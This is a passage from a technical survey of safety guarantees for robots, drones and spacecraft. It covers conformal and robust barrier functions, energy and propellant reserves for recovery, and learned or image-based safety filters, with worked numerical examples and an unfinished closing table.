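Using such a margin in a robust CBF can break the assumption that justified it. The margin changes the controller, and the new controller takes the machine to different states, where the model may be less accurate. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one state variable x, which must stay at or above zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, so commands work in the opposite direction. In the test runs, the command is always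 −0.3, which makes x grow, so every run is safe. The largest errors in these runs give a margin of 1.34 at the 90% level. The filter with this margin issues commands that it calculates will increase x, but they decrease it, and every run becomes unsafe within two seconds.

A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but smaller errors can also grow when a controller changes. The remedy that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose is to change the controller in small steps and collect new runs after each one. Let r be the current margin, q the conformal margin from the newest runs, and κ a bound on how much the largest error can change per unit change in the margin. The next margin r′ must satisfy

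r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

With r = 0.4, q = 0.5 and κ = 0.2, the smallest solution is 0.525, so the method adds 0.025 for the change of controller. The guarantee then covers the next controller for a fixed period, with a stated probability. The method needs at least 600 runs per update for a 95% guarantee that holds with 95% confidence in the test data. The theoretical bound for κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, and the update formula works only if κ is below 1.

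*Adaptive conformal inference* drops exchangeability altogether and adjusts the margin during operation. After every step, the algorithm updates the error rate a that it uses to set the margin:

a_next = a + η(0.01 − m),

where η is a step size and m is 1 if the prediction error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. Each miss makes the next margin more cautious. In the long run, the error exceeds the margin in 1% of steps, even if conditions keep changing. At ten steps per second, that is 360 misses an hour, and nothing prevents them from occurring in a row.

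Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, point out that the update is the same for a near miss and a catastrophe. They multiply m by 1 + βc, where c is the cost of the constraint violation, between 0 and 1, and β is a chosen weight. With β = 10, a violation of half the maximum cost produces about six times the usual correction. If the controller always finds a command that satisfies its constraint, this method limits both the long-run frequency of violations and their average cost. This is reasonable for a room temperature or a preferred following distance, where the system can make up for an occasional violation. But the larger correction comes only after the violation, which is too late if the violation was a collision.

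### When the bound or the distribution is wrong

A worst-case guarantee needs no probabilities and covers disturbances that persist, occur together or are meant to cause harm. A probabilistic guarantee doesn't keep the robot off usable floor space to guard against combinations of faults that hardly ever occur. Wu and colleagues add that strict invariance is often unattainable when the dynamics are unknown and keep changing. The two approaches also fail in different ways.

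Suppose tests show the strength of the cart's brakes to be normally distributed, with a mean of 1.9 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². With the delay included, a cart that starts to react 1.73 metres from the wall at 2 m/s hits it in one case in a thousand. The worst-case design, which assumes brakes of at least 1.5 m/s², requires 1.82 metres, 9 centimetres more than this probabilistic design.

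If the floor gets wet and the mean braking deceleration falls to 1.6 m/s², the probabilistic design fails in 46% of cases instead of 0.1%. The worst-case design fails only in the 16% of cases in which the brakes are weaker than 1.5 m/s², and usually not by much. With brakes of 1.4 m/s², the cart hits the wall at just under 0.6 m/s.

The bound for the robot near the ledge is similarly sensitive to the size of the bumps. If their standard deviation is 7 centimetres instead of 5, the bound on the robot's chance of falling from 1 metre away rises from 0.03% to 1.7%.

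A wet floor affects every stop that day and every cart in the building, so calculations that treat failures as independent no longer apply. A worst-case bound is safer for such persistent, shared conditions. Probabilities are better suited to fast, well-measured noise, such as the jitter of a distance sensor, where a worst-case bound would keep far more floor clear than the noise justifies. One design can use both, with a fixed lower limit on braking and a probability for the sensor noise. Its guarantee is then probabilistic and holds only while braking stays above the limit.

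## What recovery costs in energy, fuel and other resources

A recovery action can withstand every disturbance within its assumed bound and still fail because the battery runs out on the way. Suppose a small drone is 300 metres from its charger. In still air it flies back at 1 m/s and draws 60 watts, so the return takes 300 seconds and uses 18,000 joules, or 5 watt-hours (Wh). A headwind that cuts its speed to 0.75 m/s and raises its power to 90 watts doubles the energy needed to 10 Wh, because the drone draws 50% more power and takes a third longer. With 8 Wh left, the drone could return in still air but would come down 60 metres short of the charger in this headwind.

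### The reserve as part of the state

To prevent this, a designer can treat the resource as an extra state variable, as Hobbs and colleagues did with a spacecraft's fuel. Let E be the amount spent so far and B the budget. The *renewal set* N contains the states in which the machine is safe and can replenish the resource, such as a drone sitting on its charger. The cost of recovery from a state x is

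c(x) = min over policies π of max over disturbances w of the resource used between x and N,

where a policy that breaks a constraint counts as infinitely expensive. The task may continue only while

B − E ≥ c(x).

At a distance of d metres, the drone's c is d/60 Wh in still air and d/30 Wh with the headwind. For any given charge, allowing for the wind therefore halves the distance at which the drone may still be working. The loss over a whole flight is slightly smaller. With a 20 Wh battery, a drone that flies out in still air but has to allow for a headwind on the way back must turn round after 400 metres instead of 600, which reduces the area it can reach by more than half.

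The difference h = B − E − c(x) works like a barrier function. While the drone flies away from the charger at 1 m/s, it uses 60 joules per second and adds 120 joules per second to the reserve it needs, so h falls by 180 joules per second. Hovering slows this fall but doesn't stop it. When h reaches zero, the drone has to fly home. In the assumed headwind, the charge and the required reserve then both fall by 90 joules per second, so h stays at zero. Without that headwind, the drone lands with half of its reserve unused.

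The energy needed to return rises much faster than the wind speed. If a stronger headwind cut the drone's ground speed to 0.25 m/s at the same 90 watts, the return would take 30 Wh, and in a wind that stopped the drone, no battery would be large enough. Adding a fixed percentage to the still-air figure is therefore a poor substitute for stating a limit on the wind.

Adding a state variable usually makes a region much harder to compute. The designer can avoid that here because extra charge never makes the return harder. The designer only needs to compute c once for each original state and compare it with the remaining charge.

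*EARS-Info* (2026), a method for exploration with several robots, uses a rough estimate of c. Each robot must keep at least 0.55d + 5 units of charge, where d is the number of grid cells to the nearest base, counted along rows and columns. The paper explains that this is not a formal guarantee, because d ignores obstacles and the rule leaves out the charge needed for the robot's next move. For example, if each move uses half a unit, a robot 10 cells from its base must keep 10.5 units, enough for 21 moves. If a wall lengthens the way home to 22 cells, a robot with only that much charge is stranded. When no move is permitted, the robot stays in place, where it can't recharge. None of the simulated runs ended in an incident, but that result holds only for the tested scenarios.

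### Energy-sufficiency barriers

An *energy-sufficiency CBF* enforces the reserve with a quadratic program. *Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (2019) combined such a barrier with a control Lyapunov function that draws the robot to its charger, and tested the method on a team of ground robots. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, extended the approach to buildings that the robot has not yet mapped. Their barrier is

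h = B − E − (P(v)/v)·D,

where v is the planned return speed, P(v) the power the robot draws at that speed, and D the distance to the charging area along a path from an ordinary path planner. The fraction P(v)/v is the energy per metre.

The filter brings the robot home by moving a reference point along the return path, while a second barrier keeps the robot within a fixed distance of that point. As long as there is energy to spare, the start of the path follows the robot, and the task controller can move the robot freely. During this time, the planner keeps generating new return paths. The filter accepts a new path only if the energy condition still holds, and otherwise extends the old one to the robot's current position. When h approaches zero, the filter freezes the path and moves the point towards the charger.

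The proof assumes fixed obstacles, a robot that follows velocity commands or drives like a simple wheeled vehicle, and a known power model of the form P(v) = m₀ + m₁v + m₂v². The energy per metre is then m₀/v + m₁ + m₂v, which is lowest at v = √(m₀/m₂). Below that speed, the robot uses more energy per metre because its computers and sensors run for longer. Fouad and colleagues fitted a model to a real rover. With 20 watts added for the rover's equipment, the model gives 247 joules per metre for driving in a straight line at 0.1 m/s, 88 at 0.5 m/s, and a minimum of 80 at 0.87 m/s.

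If the robot draws more power than the model predicts, the reference point moves faster and the robot speeds up to follow it. Below the most economical speed, the one that uses the least energy per metre, speeding up saves energy, so the robot can tolerate some extra power draw. Fouad and colleagues derive the limit, beyond which no steady speed satisfies the constraints. For a planned return at 0.5 m/s, the limit is 7.3 watts under the fitted model, a sixth of the expected power. At that limit, even the most economical speed uses the whole reserve of 88 joules per metre. A robot that plans to return at the most economical speed has no such tolerance. The drone's headwind, which doubled the energy per metre, would far exceed what the robot can tolerate in either case, so the power model has to include wind from the start.

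A simulated robot explored three mazes, each 30 metres square, with an energy budget of 12 kilojoules per trip. It used either the barrier or the usual practice of returning home when its charge fell to a fixed percentage. At a return speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot never exceeded its budget with thresholds of 50% and 60%, but with the barrier it explored 5% more area than with the 50% threshold and 20% more than with the 60% threshold. With a 30% threshold it explored more than with the barrier, but exceeded its budget in many runs. At 0.1 m/s, it exceeded its budget in most runs with the thresholds and much less often with the barrier.

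The energy used per metre explains the pattern. Thirty per cent of the budget is 3.6 kilojoules, which takes the robot 41 metres at 0.5 m/s but only 15 metres at 0.1 m/s, and a path out of a maze can easily be longer than that. If the robot is near the charger when it turns back at the same threshold, it arrives with charge left over.

In a test on the real rover, with an energy budget B of 7 kilojoules and a return speed of 0.2 m/s, the robot mapped a set of corridors and used up its budget almost exactly as it reached the charging area. The battery swap was simulated. Because the method is designed to use the whole budget by the time the robot arrives, B should be well below the energy the battery actually holds.

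Reserving energy also makes robots perform their task less well. In *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026), four small wheeled robots had to spread out over a target area within a 4-metre square. They started with charges between 24% and 89%. The one with the lowest charge drove to the charging zone first, and another took a detour to stay near it. When a third robot had to recharge about 40 seconds into the run, the others moved around it and the team matched its target less well.

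The choice of recovery path also affects the energy reserve. *Energy-Constrained Resilient Multi-Robot Coverage Control* (2025) reserves enough energy for the fastest path to the charger and mentions the path with the lowest consumption as an alternative. On Fouad's rover, returning at 2 m/s would take 22% more energy per metre than returning at the most energy-efficient speed. A fast return makes sense if the robot is needed again soon, but it leaves less energy for the task.

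### Renewable budgets in gatekeeper

A barrier function requires a differentiable formula for the remaining energy. The gatekeeper method, which commits only to trajectories that end in a backup set, can simulate energy consumption instead. *Eclares* (2023) applied gatekeeper to the battery of a simulated quadrotor and recomputed the committed trajectory every two seconds.

When several robots share a charger, a robot with enough energy to reach it may still find it in use. *meSch* (2024) therefore checks energy but also keeps a minimum gap between arrivals, sending a robot to the charger early if two visits would clash. In a simulated comparison, the scheduling rule alone prevented clashes but let the charge fall below the minimum four times, which never happened with the energy check added. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025)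 simulated four quadrotors that shared a charger on a moving rover, with gaps long enough that at most two were travelling to or from it at once.

Scheduling cannot make up for too few chargers. Naveed and colleagues built a quadrotor that can hover for 15 minutes. If each charging visit took five minutes, including the gap before the next visit, one charger could serve four such quadrotors, and a fifth would have to stay on the ground.

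In *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou generalise the method to any resource that a machine uses up and can renew somewhere. They object that an earlier energy CBF by Notomista, Ruf and Egerstedt assumes a simple battery model and a robot that follows velocity commands. Their own budget equation allows any known rate of consumption P:

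dE/dt = P(x, u) outside N,  E = E₀ on entering N,

where P is never negative and E₀ is below the budget B. Let F be the set of states that the sensors have so far shown to be safe. A candidate trajectory that reaches the renewal set at time T is valid if

- x(t) ∈ F at every moment up to T
- E(t) ≤ B at every moment up to T
- x(T) ∈ N.

The machine must also be able to stay in N, where E remains at E₀. The usual gatekeeper proof then covers the budget as well as safety. The proof assumes that F and N never shrink as the machine explores.

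Gatekeeper can wait longer before switching to a return path if that path has a lower cost. The ReRoot algorithm finds low-cost return paths by growing trees backwards from the renewal sets. It samples a state in F and connects it to the neighbour that gives the lowest-cost known route to a renewal set. It then reconnects any nearby states that would have a lower-cost route through the new state, even if this moves them to a tree with a different root. As the number of samples grows, the cost of the routes approaches the minimum. To build a candidate, the planner only has to join one of these trees and follow it to its root.

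Cherenson and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aircraft without satellite navigation. The aircraft flies at 10 m/s and works out its position by tracking features on the ground with a camera. It must keep at least eight features in view. Its position error grows by 3 centimetres for every metre flown and resets to zero when it sees a known landmark. The budget is therefore position error rather than fuel. With an error limit of 9 metres, the aircraft can fly 300 metres between landmarks. It can't hover, so each renewal set is a circle with a radius of 10 metres around a landmark.

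The direct route to the goal crossed a stretch of field with too few features. The aircraft returned to its starting point to reset the error, mapping more of the field on the way, and got further on the next attempt. After several such trips it reached a halfway landmark it had not known about at the start, and then the goal. The error never exceeded 9 metres, and the camera always had at least eight features in view.

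With a limit of 5 metres, the aircraft could fly only 167 metres between landmarks. It could not reach the halfway landmark or the goal, so it flew out and back in an endless loop. Both constraints held throughout. A real aircraft would run out of fuel, because landmarks correct its position estimate but don't refuel it. Cherenson's group leave handling several budgets at once to future work.

The simulation also treats 3% as the exact error rate, but a guarantee requires it to be an upper limit. If the actual rate were 4%, the aircraft could be 12 metres off after flying 300 metres, while its own budget calculation would still give 9 metres.

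### Escape burns in orbit

A spacecraft usually can't refuel, so its recovery has to end where it can stay safe without using propellant. In *Fast, Safe, and Propellant-Efficient Spacecraft Planning under Clohessy-Wiltshire-Hill Dynamics*, Starek, Schmerling and colleagues (2016) plan a chaser spacecraft's approach to a target in a circular orbit. From every planned state, the chaser must be able to escape by coasting and then making a single burn to enter a circular orbit higher or lower than the target's.

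The keep-out zone extends 35 metres above and below the target. A circular orbit at least 35 metres higher or lower than the target's never enters the zone, and under the standard equations the chaser can stay in that orbit without thrust. The chaser slowly drifts away from the target, by about 330 metres per revolution if its orbit is 35 metres higher.

Engineers measure how much propulsion a manoeuvre needs by its *delta-v*, the total change in velocity that the thrusters must produce. The delta-v of an escape depends on when the chaser fires its thrusters. For example, a chaser in a 90-minute orbit might circle its target on an ellipse whose closest points are 100 metres away. At the highest or lowest point of the ellipse, a burn of 5.8 cm/s puts it into a safe circular orbit. If it burns when it has just risen 35 metres above the target's orbit, it needs 11 cm/s. Starek's method calculates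 when the escape needs the least delta-v. On this ellipse the chaser never has to wait more than 45 minutes for that moment, and it stays clear of the keep-out zone while it waits. For a 500-kilogram chaser whose gas leaves the nozzles at 700 m/s, the smaller burn uses about 42 grams of propellant.

The reserve has to cover what the thrusters use, which is more than the change in velocity alone would require. Thrusters mounted in fixed directions partly cancel each other out when the required direction lies between them. In one planned approach, the velocity changes added up to 0.81 m/s, but the thrusters had to produce 1.01 m/s. In another, which also left the plane of the orbit, the figures were 0.42 and 0.62 m/s. A reserve based on the velocity changes would be about a fifth too small for the first approach and a third too small for the second.

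Using less propellant on the approach can also complicate the escape. Starek and colleagues save propellant by merging two burns that would take place at the same moment. The chaser then never reaches the intermediate velocity from which the planned escape begins, so the escape needs an additional burn and a new check.

The planning problem minimises propellant use but doesn't limit the total, and the tests set no upper limit on the size of a burn. The proof therefore shows that an escape exists, but not that the tank still holds enough propellant for it. A designer could add that guarantee by requiring enough remaining delta-v at every planned state to escape from there.

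### Reserved control authority

*Control authority* is the force or torque that a machine's actuators can produce. Even with a full tank of fuel, a machine may lack the control authority to recover if the thruster needed for recovery has failed. *Reserved* control authority is the part that the safety proof does not rely on for one purpose, so that it is available for another or to make up for a failure.

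Starek's group require the escape to work even with any two thrusters stuck off. A spacecraft with 12 thrusters would have 79 cases to check for each state: no failure, 12 single failures and 66 pairs. Solving a small optimisation problem for each case shows whether the remaining thrusters can produce the burn without making the spacecraft spin. Because the answer doesn't depend on when the spacecraft arrives at a state, ground computers can check the cases in advance and store the results.

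A recovery that has to do two things at once also needs a reserve of actuator capacity. Suppose a quadrotor's rotors can lift one and a half times its weight. In level flight it can brake at up to 1.12 times the acceleration of gravity, so it stops from 10 m/s in 4.6 metres. If it may also have to accelerate upwards at 0.2 times the acceleration of gravity to clear a rising slope, it can brake at only 0.9 times the acceleration of gravity and needs 5.7 metres to stop. The invariant region therefore has to be smaller.

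Control authority usually becomes available again as soon as the task controller stops using it, whereas spent fuel is gone. Some actuators fall between these two cases. A reaction wheel turns a spacecraft by spinning in the opposite direction, and once it reaches its top speed, it can't apply any more torque to the spacecraft in the same direction. A steady disturbance of 0.001 newton-metres uses up a wheel's capacity of 10 newton-metre-seconds in under three hours. Thrusters can then slow the wheel down, which restores its capacity but uses propellant. A nearly empty battery can also reduce a quadrotor's control authority, because its lower voltage reduces the thrust that the rotors can produce.

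### Staying safe when propulsion fails

Coasting is the only recovery that needs neither propellant nor working thrusters. Engineers call a trajectory *passively safe* if the spacecraft stays clear of danger with every thruster off. Starek's group chose a recovery burn instead because passive safety rules out many efficient approaches.

In *Contingency-Aware Station-Keeping Control of Halo Orbits*, Vega, Manchester and colleagues (2024) build a passive recovery into normal operation. A halo orbit is a loop around a point where the gravity of two bodies and the spacecraft's own motion balance, such as the point beyond the far side of the Moon. These orbits are unstable, so a spacecraft that stops correcting its course soon drifts towards the Moon or away from it.

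The controller exploits this instability. Let Δx be the spacecraft's deviation from the reference orbit and q the direction in which deviations grow and carry it away from the Moon. The controller plans the cheapest burns for the next two revolutions under the constraint

Δx · q ≥ a,

where a is a small positive number. The spacecraft is then always slightly off course on the safe side, and if its propulsion fails, it should drift away from the Moon. A second constraint limits the size of the deviation, either with a ball or with an ellipsoid based on how costly each deviation is to correct.

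| Orbit | Time per revolution | Delta-v per year, ball | Delta-v per year, ellipsoid | Safe exits, ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth–Moon | 14.8 days | 0.71 m/s | 0.67 m/s | 99.92% |
| Saturn–Enceladus | 16.2 hours | 30.2 m/s | 28.8 m/s | 97.53% |

Both versions include the exit constraint, so the table doesn't show how much extra propellant that constraint requires. Around Enceladus, a moon of Saturn, the controller also has to run on board, because the usual planning process on the ground takes at least 24 hours, longer than one orbit.

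Vega and colleagues observed the safe exits in simulations where they switched off the thrusters at many points along the trajectory, so the results do not prove that every state is safe. The constraint uses a linear approximation, and for a small share of directions the chaotic dynamics send the spacecraft the wrong way. The constraint also does not guarantee a safe exit while the controller is still correcting the initial error from orbit entry, which took about a month in the Earth–Moon case and a week at Enceladus. The simulations included no errors in the measured state or in the burns, and such errors could push a spacecraft that is only just on the safe side onto the unsafe side.

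### When a certificate can leave out the cost

Most standard certificates do not account for resources. Hamilton-Jacobi value functions, Simplex, backup CBFs and the original gatekeeper establish that a recovery exists, but not that the machine has enough energy or fuel to complete it. The same is true of the recovery tube of Berrueta and colleagues, whose "recovery energy" is a measure of distance, not battery charge. Their theorem also assumes that the actuators can work against a lasting disturbance indefinitely.

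The energy needed for recovery doesn't matter for a cart with friction brakes, which uses almost none to stop and none to stay parked. It hardly matters for the racecar either, since a recovery takes a few seconds' worth of fuel and the car can then pull over.

For a longer recovery, the certificate can still omit resource use if a separate rule always reserves the most that recovery could need from anywhere in the region. If the drone never flies more than 300 metres from its charger and the wind never exceeds the assumed headwind, 10 Wh is always enough to get back, so sending it home when 10 Wh remain guarantees its return. The rule is wasteful close to the charger, since the drone needs only 1 Wh from 30 metres away. The 30% threshold in the mazes was the same kind of rule, but it failed because it reserved less than the most a recovery could need.

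A reserve for one recovery also doesn't cover the next attempt at the task. A chaser that starts with 1.2 m/s of delta-v and uses 1.01 m/s on its approach still has enough for an escape burn of 6 cm/s. It will then be safe in its circular orbit but won't have enough propellant to approach the target again.

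## Guarantees for learned controllers and learned certificates

A safety filter's proof does not depend on the task controller, so the guarantee holds even when that controller is a neural network. Learning the region that the filter enforces is riskier. Suppose a network learns the cart's region from recorded stops and underestimates the stopping distance at 2 m/s by 5%. The filter then lets the cart get as close as 95 centimetres to the wall at that speed, and the cart hits the wall at about 0.45 m/s, although the filter and the brakes both work as designed.

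A guarantee that rests on a learned barrier, region or recovery action therefore holds only if someone verifies the learned part.

### Shielding with a learned model of the dynamics

Some filters combine a proven region with a learned model. In *reinforcement learning*, software improves a controller by trial and error, which is dangerous on a real machine. Researchers in that field call a safety filter a *shield*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a linear backup controller that steers the machine to a resting state, much as the parking controller does for the cart. It also starts with an invariant region, a polytope around that state, which the machine never leaves under the backup controller.

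The shield uses a *Gaussian process* to learn how the machine moves outside this region. This statistical model predicts the next change in the state and gives a standard deviation for each prediction, which is larger where the model has less data.

As in model predictive shielding, the shield tests each command by simulating a switch to the backup controller one step later. Each predicted state is an ellipsoid rather than a point, because model uncertainty, disturbances and sensor noise accumulate over the prediction. The shield passes the command if every ellipsoid lies in the constraint set and the last one lies in the invariant region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

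The failure chances of the steps add up, so if each step is allowed a failure chance of one in 10,000, the proof gives a safety probability of at least 90% for a run of 1,000 steps.

This proof assumes that the Gaussian process's error estimates are correct and that the predicted states are close to normally distributed. It also assumes that the backup controller and its region are already available, although computing them requires a model of the machine, at least near the resting state. The ellipsoids are also a weak point, because their size is based on the normal distribution of a single variable. For a state with four variables and a tolerance of one in 10,000, such an ellipsoid contains the state with a probability of only 99.2%, not 99.99%. The chance of crossing any one flat face of the constraint set at a given moment is still at most one in 10,000, but these chances add up over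 the set's several faces and the many moments of a recovery.

The simulated tests compared the shield with CPO and PPO-Lag, two reinforcement-learning methods that limit violations only on average. The table gives the average reward and the share of safe runs at the end of training for four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole at a target speed | 31, 100% safe | 152, 98% safe | 171, 81% safe |
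| Drive up a hill, avoiding a wall | 91, 100% safe | −30, 99.5% safe | 73, 88% safe |
| Steer round an awkward obstacle | 23, 100% safe | 15, 94% safe | 34, 0% safe |
| Hop forwards without falling | 1,000, 100% safe | 1,005, 98% safe | 624, 0% safe |

The shielded controllers were safe in all ten tasks by the end of training. They had some violations early on because the Gaussian processes were still poorly calibrated, and that is when a robot learning on real hardware most needs protection.

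For the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never moved the robot. The robot earned its reward of 1,000 just for staying upright, so this result is also less impressive than it looks. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the constant intervention to the small invariant region. Finding a larger one for a robot with 11 state variables and hard contacts remains an open problem.

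### Training and checking neural barriers

Neural networks are attractive as barrier functions because they can represent regions whose shapes no low-degree polynomial can match. A training program samples states and penalises the network wherever h has the wrong sign or falls faster than the CBF condition allows. A penalty of zero does not prove that the conditions hold between the samples, so a second program, the verifier, searches for a state that violates one of them. If it finds one, the training program adds that state to its samples and trains the network again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists, or when time runs out.

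The proof is possible because many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units are active, the network is a linear function. It therefore divides the state space into flat-sided cells, and h has a constant gradient in each. If the machine's dynamics are linear too, the verifier only has to check a few linear inequalities per cell.

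The number of cells limits the method. Sixteen units have 65,536 possible patterns of activity, and 128 units have about 3 × 10³⁸. Only a small fraction of these patterns occur, and the verifier mainly needs the cells on the boundary h = 0, but the number of boundary cells still grows quickly. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, ran a recent verifier on barriers for a satellite rendezvous with six state variables. It verified a barrier with two layers of eight units in 50 seconds and one with four layers of eight units in 253 seconds. For eight layers of 16 units, it had no answer after two hours. It rejected a network with 16 layers of 16 units in six seconds, because a single counterexample ends the search.

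Other verifiers check the certificate's conditions at grid points across the state space, then use a bound on how fast the conditions can change to cover the states in between. These grids grow with the number of state variables as quickly as those for Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, although the robot will never visit most of the states they cover. With 100 points per variable, a grid over n variables has 100^n points, while a single path needs only about 100.

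Henzinger and colleagues therefore check the barrier while the machine is running. At every step, their monitor calculates a set containing every state the machine could reach within a fixed time, given the limits on its commands. If this set includes any unsafe states, the monitor finds a cell on the barrier's boundary, checks the conditions there, and works outwards through the neighbouring cells that the machine could reach. If a condition fails, the monitor raises a warning.

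The monitor has to look far enough ahead to leave time for the recovery action. If that action needs five seconds and the checks are a tenth of a second apart, each check must cover 5.2 seconds and finish within a tenth of a second. In the tests, the average check took less than 16 milliseconds, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. But the proof requires every check to finish in time, and the average doesn't show that they all did. Checks also take longest near the boundary, where the monitor has more cells to examine and the machine has the least time to spare.

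For the barrier that the offline verifier could neither verify nor refute in two hours, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 simulated approaches with a 4-second lookahead and in 164 with a 20-second lookahead. A faulty barrier can therefore be good enough in the part of the state space where the machine is operating. The monitor does not provide a response to a warning, so the machine still needs a recovery action with its own proof.

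### Barriers trained against an opponent

The satellite's barrier conditions do not account for disturbances. Engineers can include them by training two networks to play the game behind the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, one as the controller and the other as the disturbance. Both networks learn from the same value function, which approximates the equation's solution without a grid. *Synthesis and deployment of maximal robust control barrier functions* (2026) uses this adversarial reinforcement learning to produce robust barriers. In the ideal case, the zero level of the value function is the boundary of the largest region in which the machine can withstand every disturbance within the assumed bound.

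A learned opponent may be weaker than the worst case. Suppose the disturbance on the cart can reach 0.4 m/s², but the opponent has learned to push at only 0.3 m/s². The region produced by training then includes a cart moving at 2 m/s towards a wall 1.18 metres away. Under the full disturbance the cart needs 1.25 metres to stop, so if it starts braking at the edge of this region, it hits the wall at about 0.5 m/s. Training for longer may strengthen the opponent, but only a separate check can show that no stronger one exists.

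### Safety filters that work from camera images

For some harms, nobody can write down the constraint set. For example, a robot arm will spill an open bag of sweets if it lifts the bag by the wrong end, but no simple distance in the robot's state variables predicts the spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) instead learn the whole filter from camera images.

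The first step is to train a *world model*, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how those numbers will change after a command. A second network learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then produces a recovery controller and a value function, which estimates whether failure is still avoidable. This last step causes no further real failures, such as spilled sweets, because the failures happen only in the model's predictions.

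This method was compared with an exact solution on a simulated car with three state variables. From 250 starting states in which the exact controller kept the car safe, the image-based controller succeeded in 240. A learned controller with access to the true state succeeded in 246, so working with images caused much of the remaining error.

The hardware test used a Franka arm, a common research robot with seven joints, and a bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 careful lifts and 150 spills. The task controller was trained on demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it tended to grip the closed end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four runs spilled a single Skittle each, and the other spilled 24% of the bag. The filter barely interfered with a well-trained controller.

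The filter still worked with bags in new colours and a black tablecloth. But when the group replaced the Skittles with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, it failed to prevent spills from two of the three varieties. In one case it began to intervene too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the network recognised the new bags as similar but could not predict how they would move. They acknowledge that their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the failure classifier and the value function can all be wrong.

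Nobody can currently verify such a filter the way they can verify a small neural barrier. Its image encoder alone has 14 million parameters, and a verifier would also need a correct model of how a bag of sweets behaves.

### Regions learned from demonstrations

Robots that learn tasks by imitating human demonstrations often fail when an object is in a slightly different place. Two studies from the University of New Hampshire present methods that estimate the region in which such a robot succeeds and return the robot to that region whenever it leaves.

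In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) define the region by what the robot's camera can see. They slightly vary the arm positions from the demonstrations and generate the image the camera would record from each new position, using *Gaussian splatting*, which builds a three-dimensional scene from photographs. A position belongs to the region if the goal object is visible and the image resembles the training images. A quadratic program keeps the arm inside the region.

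They call the result an "execution guarantee". In its weaker form, a robot that starts in the region achieves its best attainable success rate, even if that rate is only 50%. In the stronger form, a robot that stays in the region eventually reaches its goal.

In tests on a real Franka arm, the robot picked up a sweet and put it in a bin in 50% to 70% of runs without the region and 82% to 87% with it, still failing roughly one run in seven. In the runs that Ahmed and colleagues illustrate, the filtered robot stayed inside the region throughout. If it also did so in the failed runs, those runs contradict the stronger form of the guarantee. Nagumo's theorem, on which they rely, can at most show that the camera keeps the sweet in view, not that the gripper picks it up.

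The printed formulas don't support even that much. Because h is the product of two scores between 0 and 1, it is never negative, so the set h ≥ 0 contains every position. The quadratic program also limits how fast h may rise, but a barrier condition has to limit how fast h falls.

In their next method, *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) also score how well the gripper could grasp the object. They build a digital twin of the robot's workspace from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes. They then run the robot's controller in it about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40% of these runs fail. A network then learns a function Q that estimates the lowest combined score in the rest of the run. If Q is negative for the next command, the filter changes the command in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. If Q is still negative after ten steps,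 the recovery halts.

With this filter, a real Franka arm succeeded in all 50 attempts at picking up a sweet and all 50 at moving one to a bowl. Without it, the reported success rates were 25% and 20%, though the first figure can't be exact, since a quarter of 50 runs is 12.5. The objects were displaced by up to 5 centimetres and rotated by up to 30 degrees, and the filter became unreliable outside that range.

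Ahmed and Begum call their region "empirical" and say it offers no formal guarantee. They limit how steeply Q can change between nearby states and commands, so that its values can be interpolated between the simulated runs. This would be a proof only if the real outcome also changed gradually, but a grasp can go from firm to slipping within a millimetre. The digital twin reproduces the robot's movements and camera images but not the forces of contact. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

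The 50 successes do support a statistical guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the robot succeeds in at least 94% of attempts at each task, as long as conditions vary as they did in the test. The arithmetic is the same as for test miles. This guarantee comes from the test runs alone, so it would be just as strong if the robot had no region. It also covers only success at the task, not whether the arm would avoid a person's hand.

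### Correcting a learned filter during operation

A filter that uses a learned value function usually switches to the recovery controller when the value falls below a fixed threshold. If the function overestimates how safe a state is, the threshold is too low. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses conformal prediction to adjust the threshold before deployment, then tests the adjusted filter on the runs it produces. This test is necessary because changing the filter changes which states the machine reaches, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues showed.

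*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) adjusts the threshold while the machine is running. Before each step, the filter predicts the safety value Q of the next command. One step later, it uses a new image to calculate a better estimate R. It records how far Q exceeded R and uses adaptive conformal inference to set an allowance q for such errors. The task controller may act only if Q − q is above the required margin.

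As usual with this method, the theorem covers only the long-run share of steps in which the error exceeds the allowance. At the test settings, this share is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps but may be 21 points away after 100, so the theorem guarantees little for short runs.

In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. The table shows averages over 25 runs of 1,000 steps each.

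| Filter | Steps rated unsafe | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
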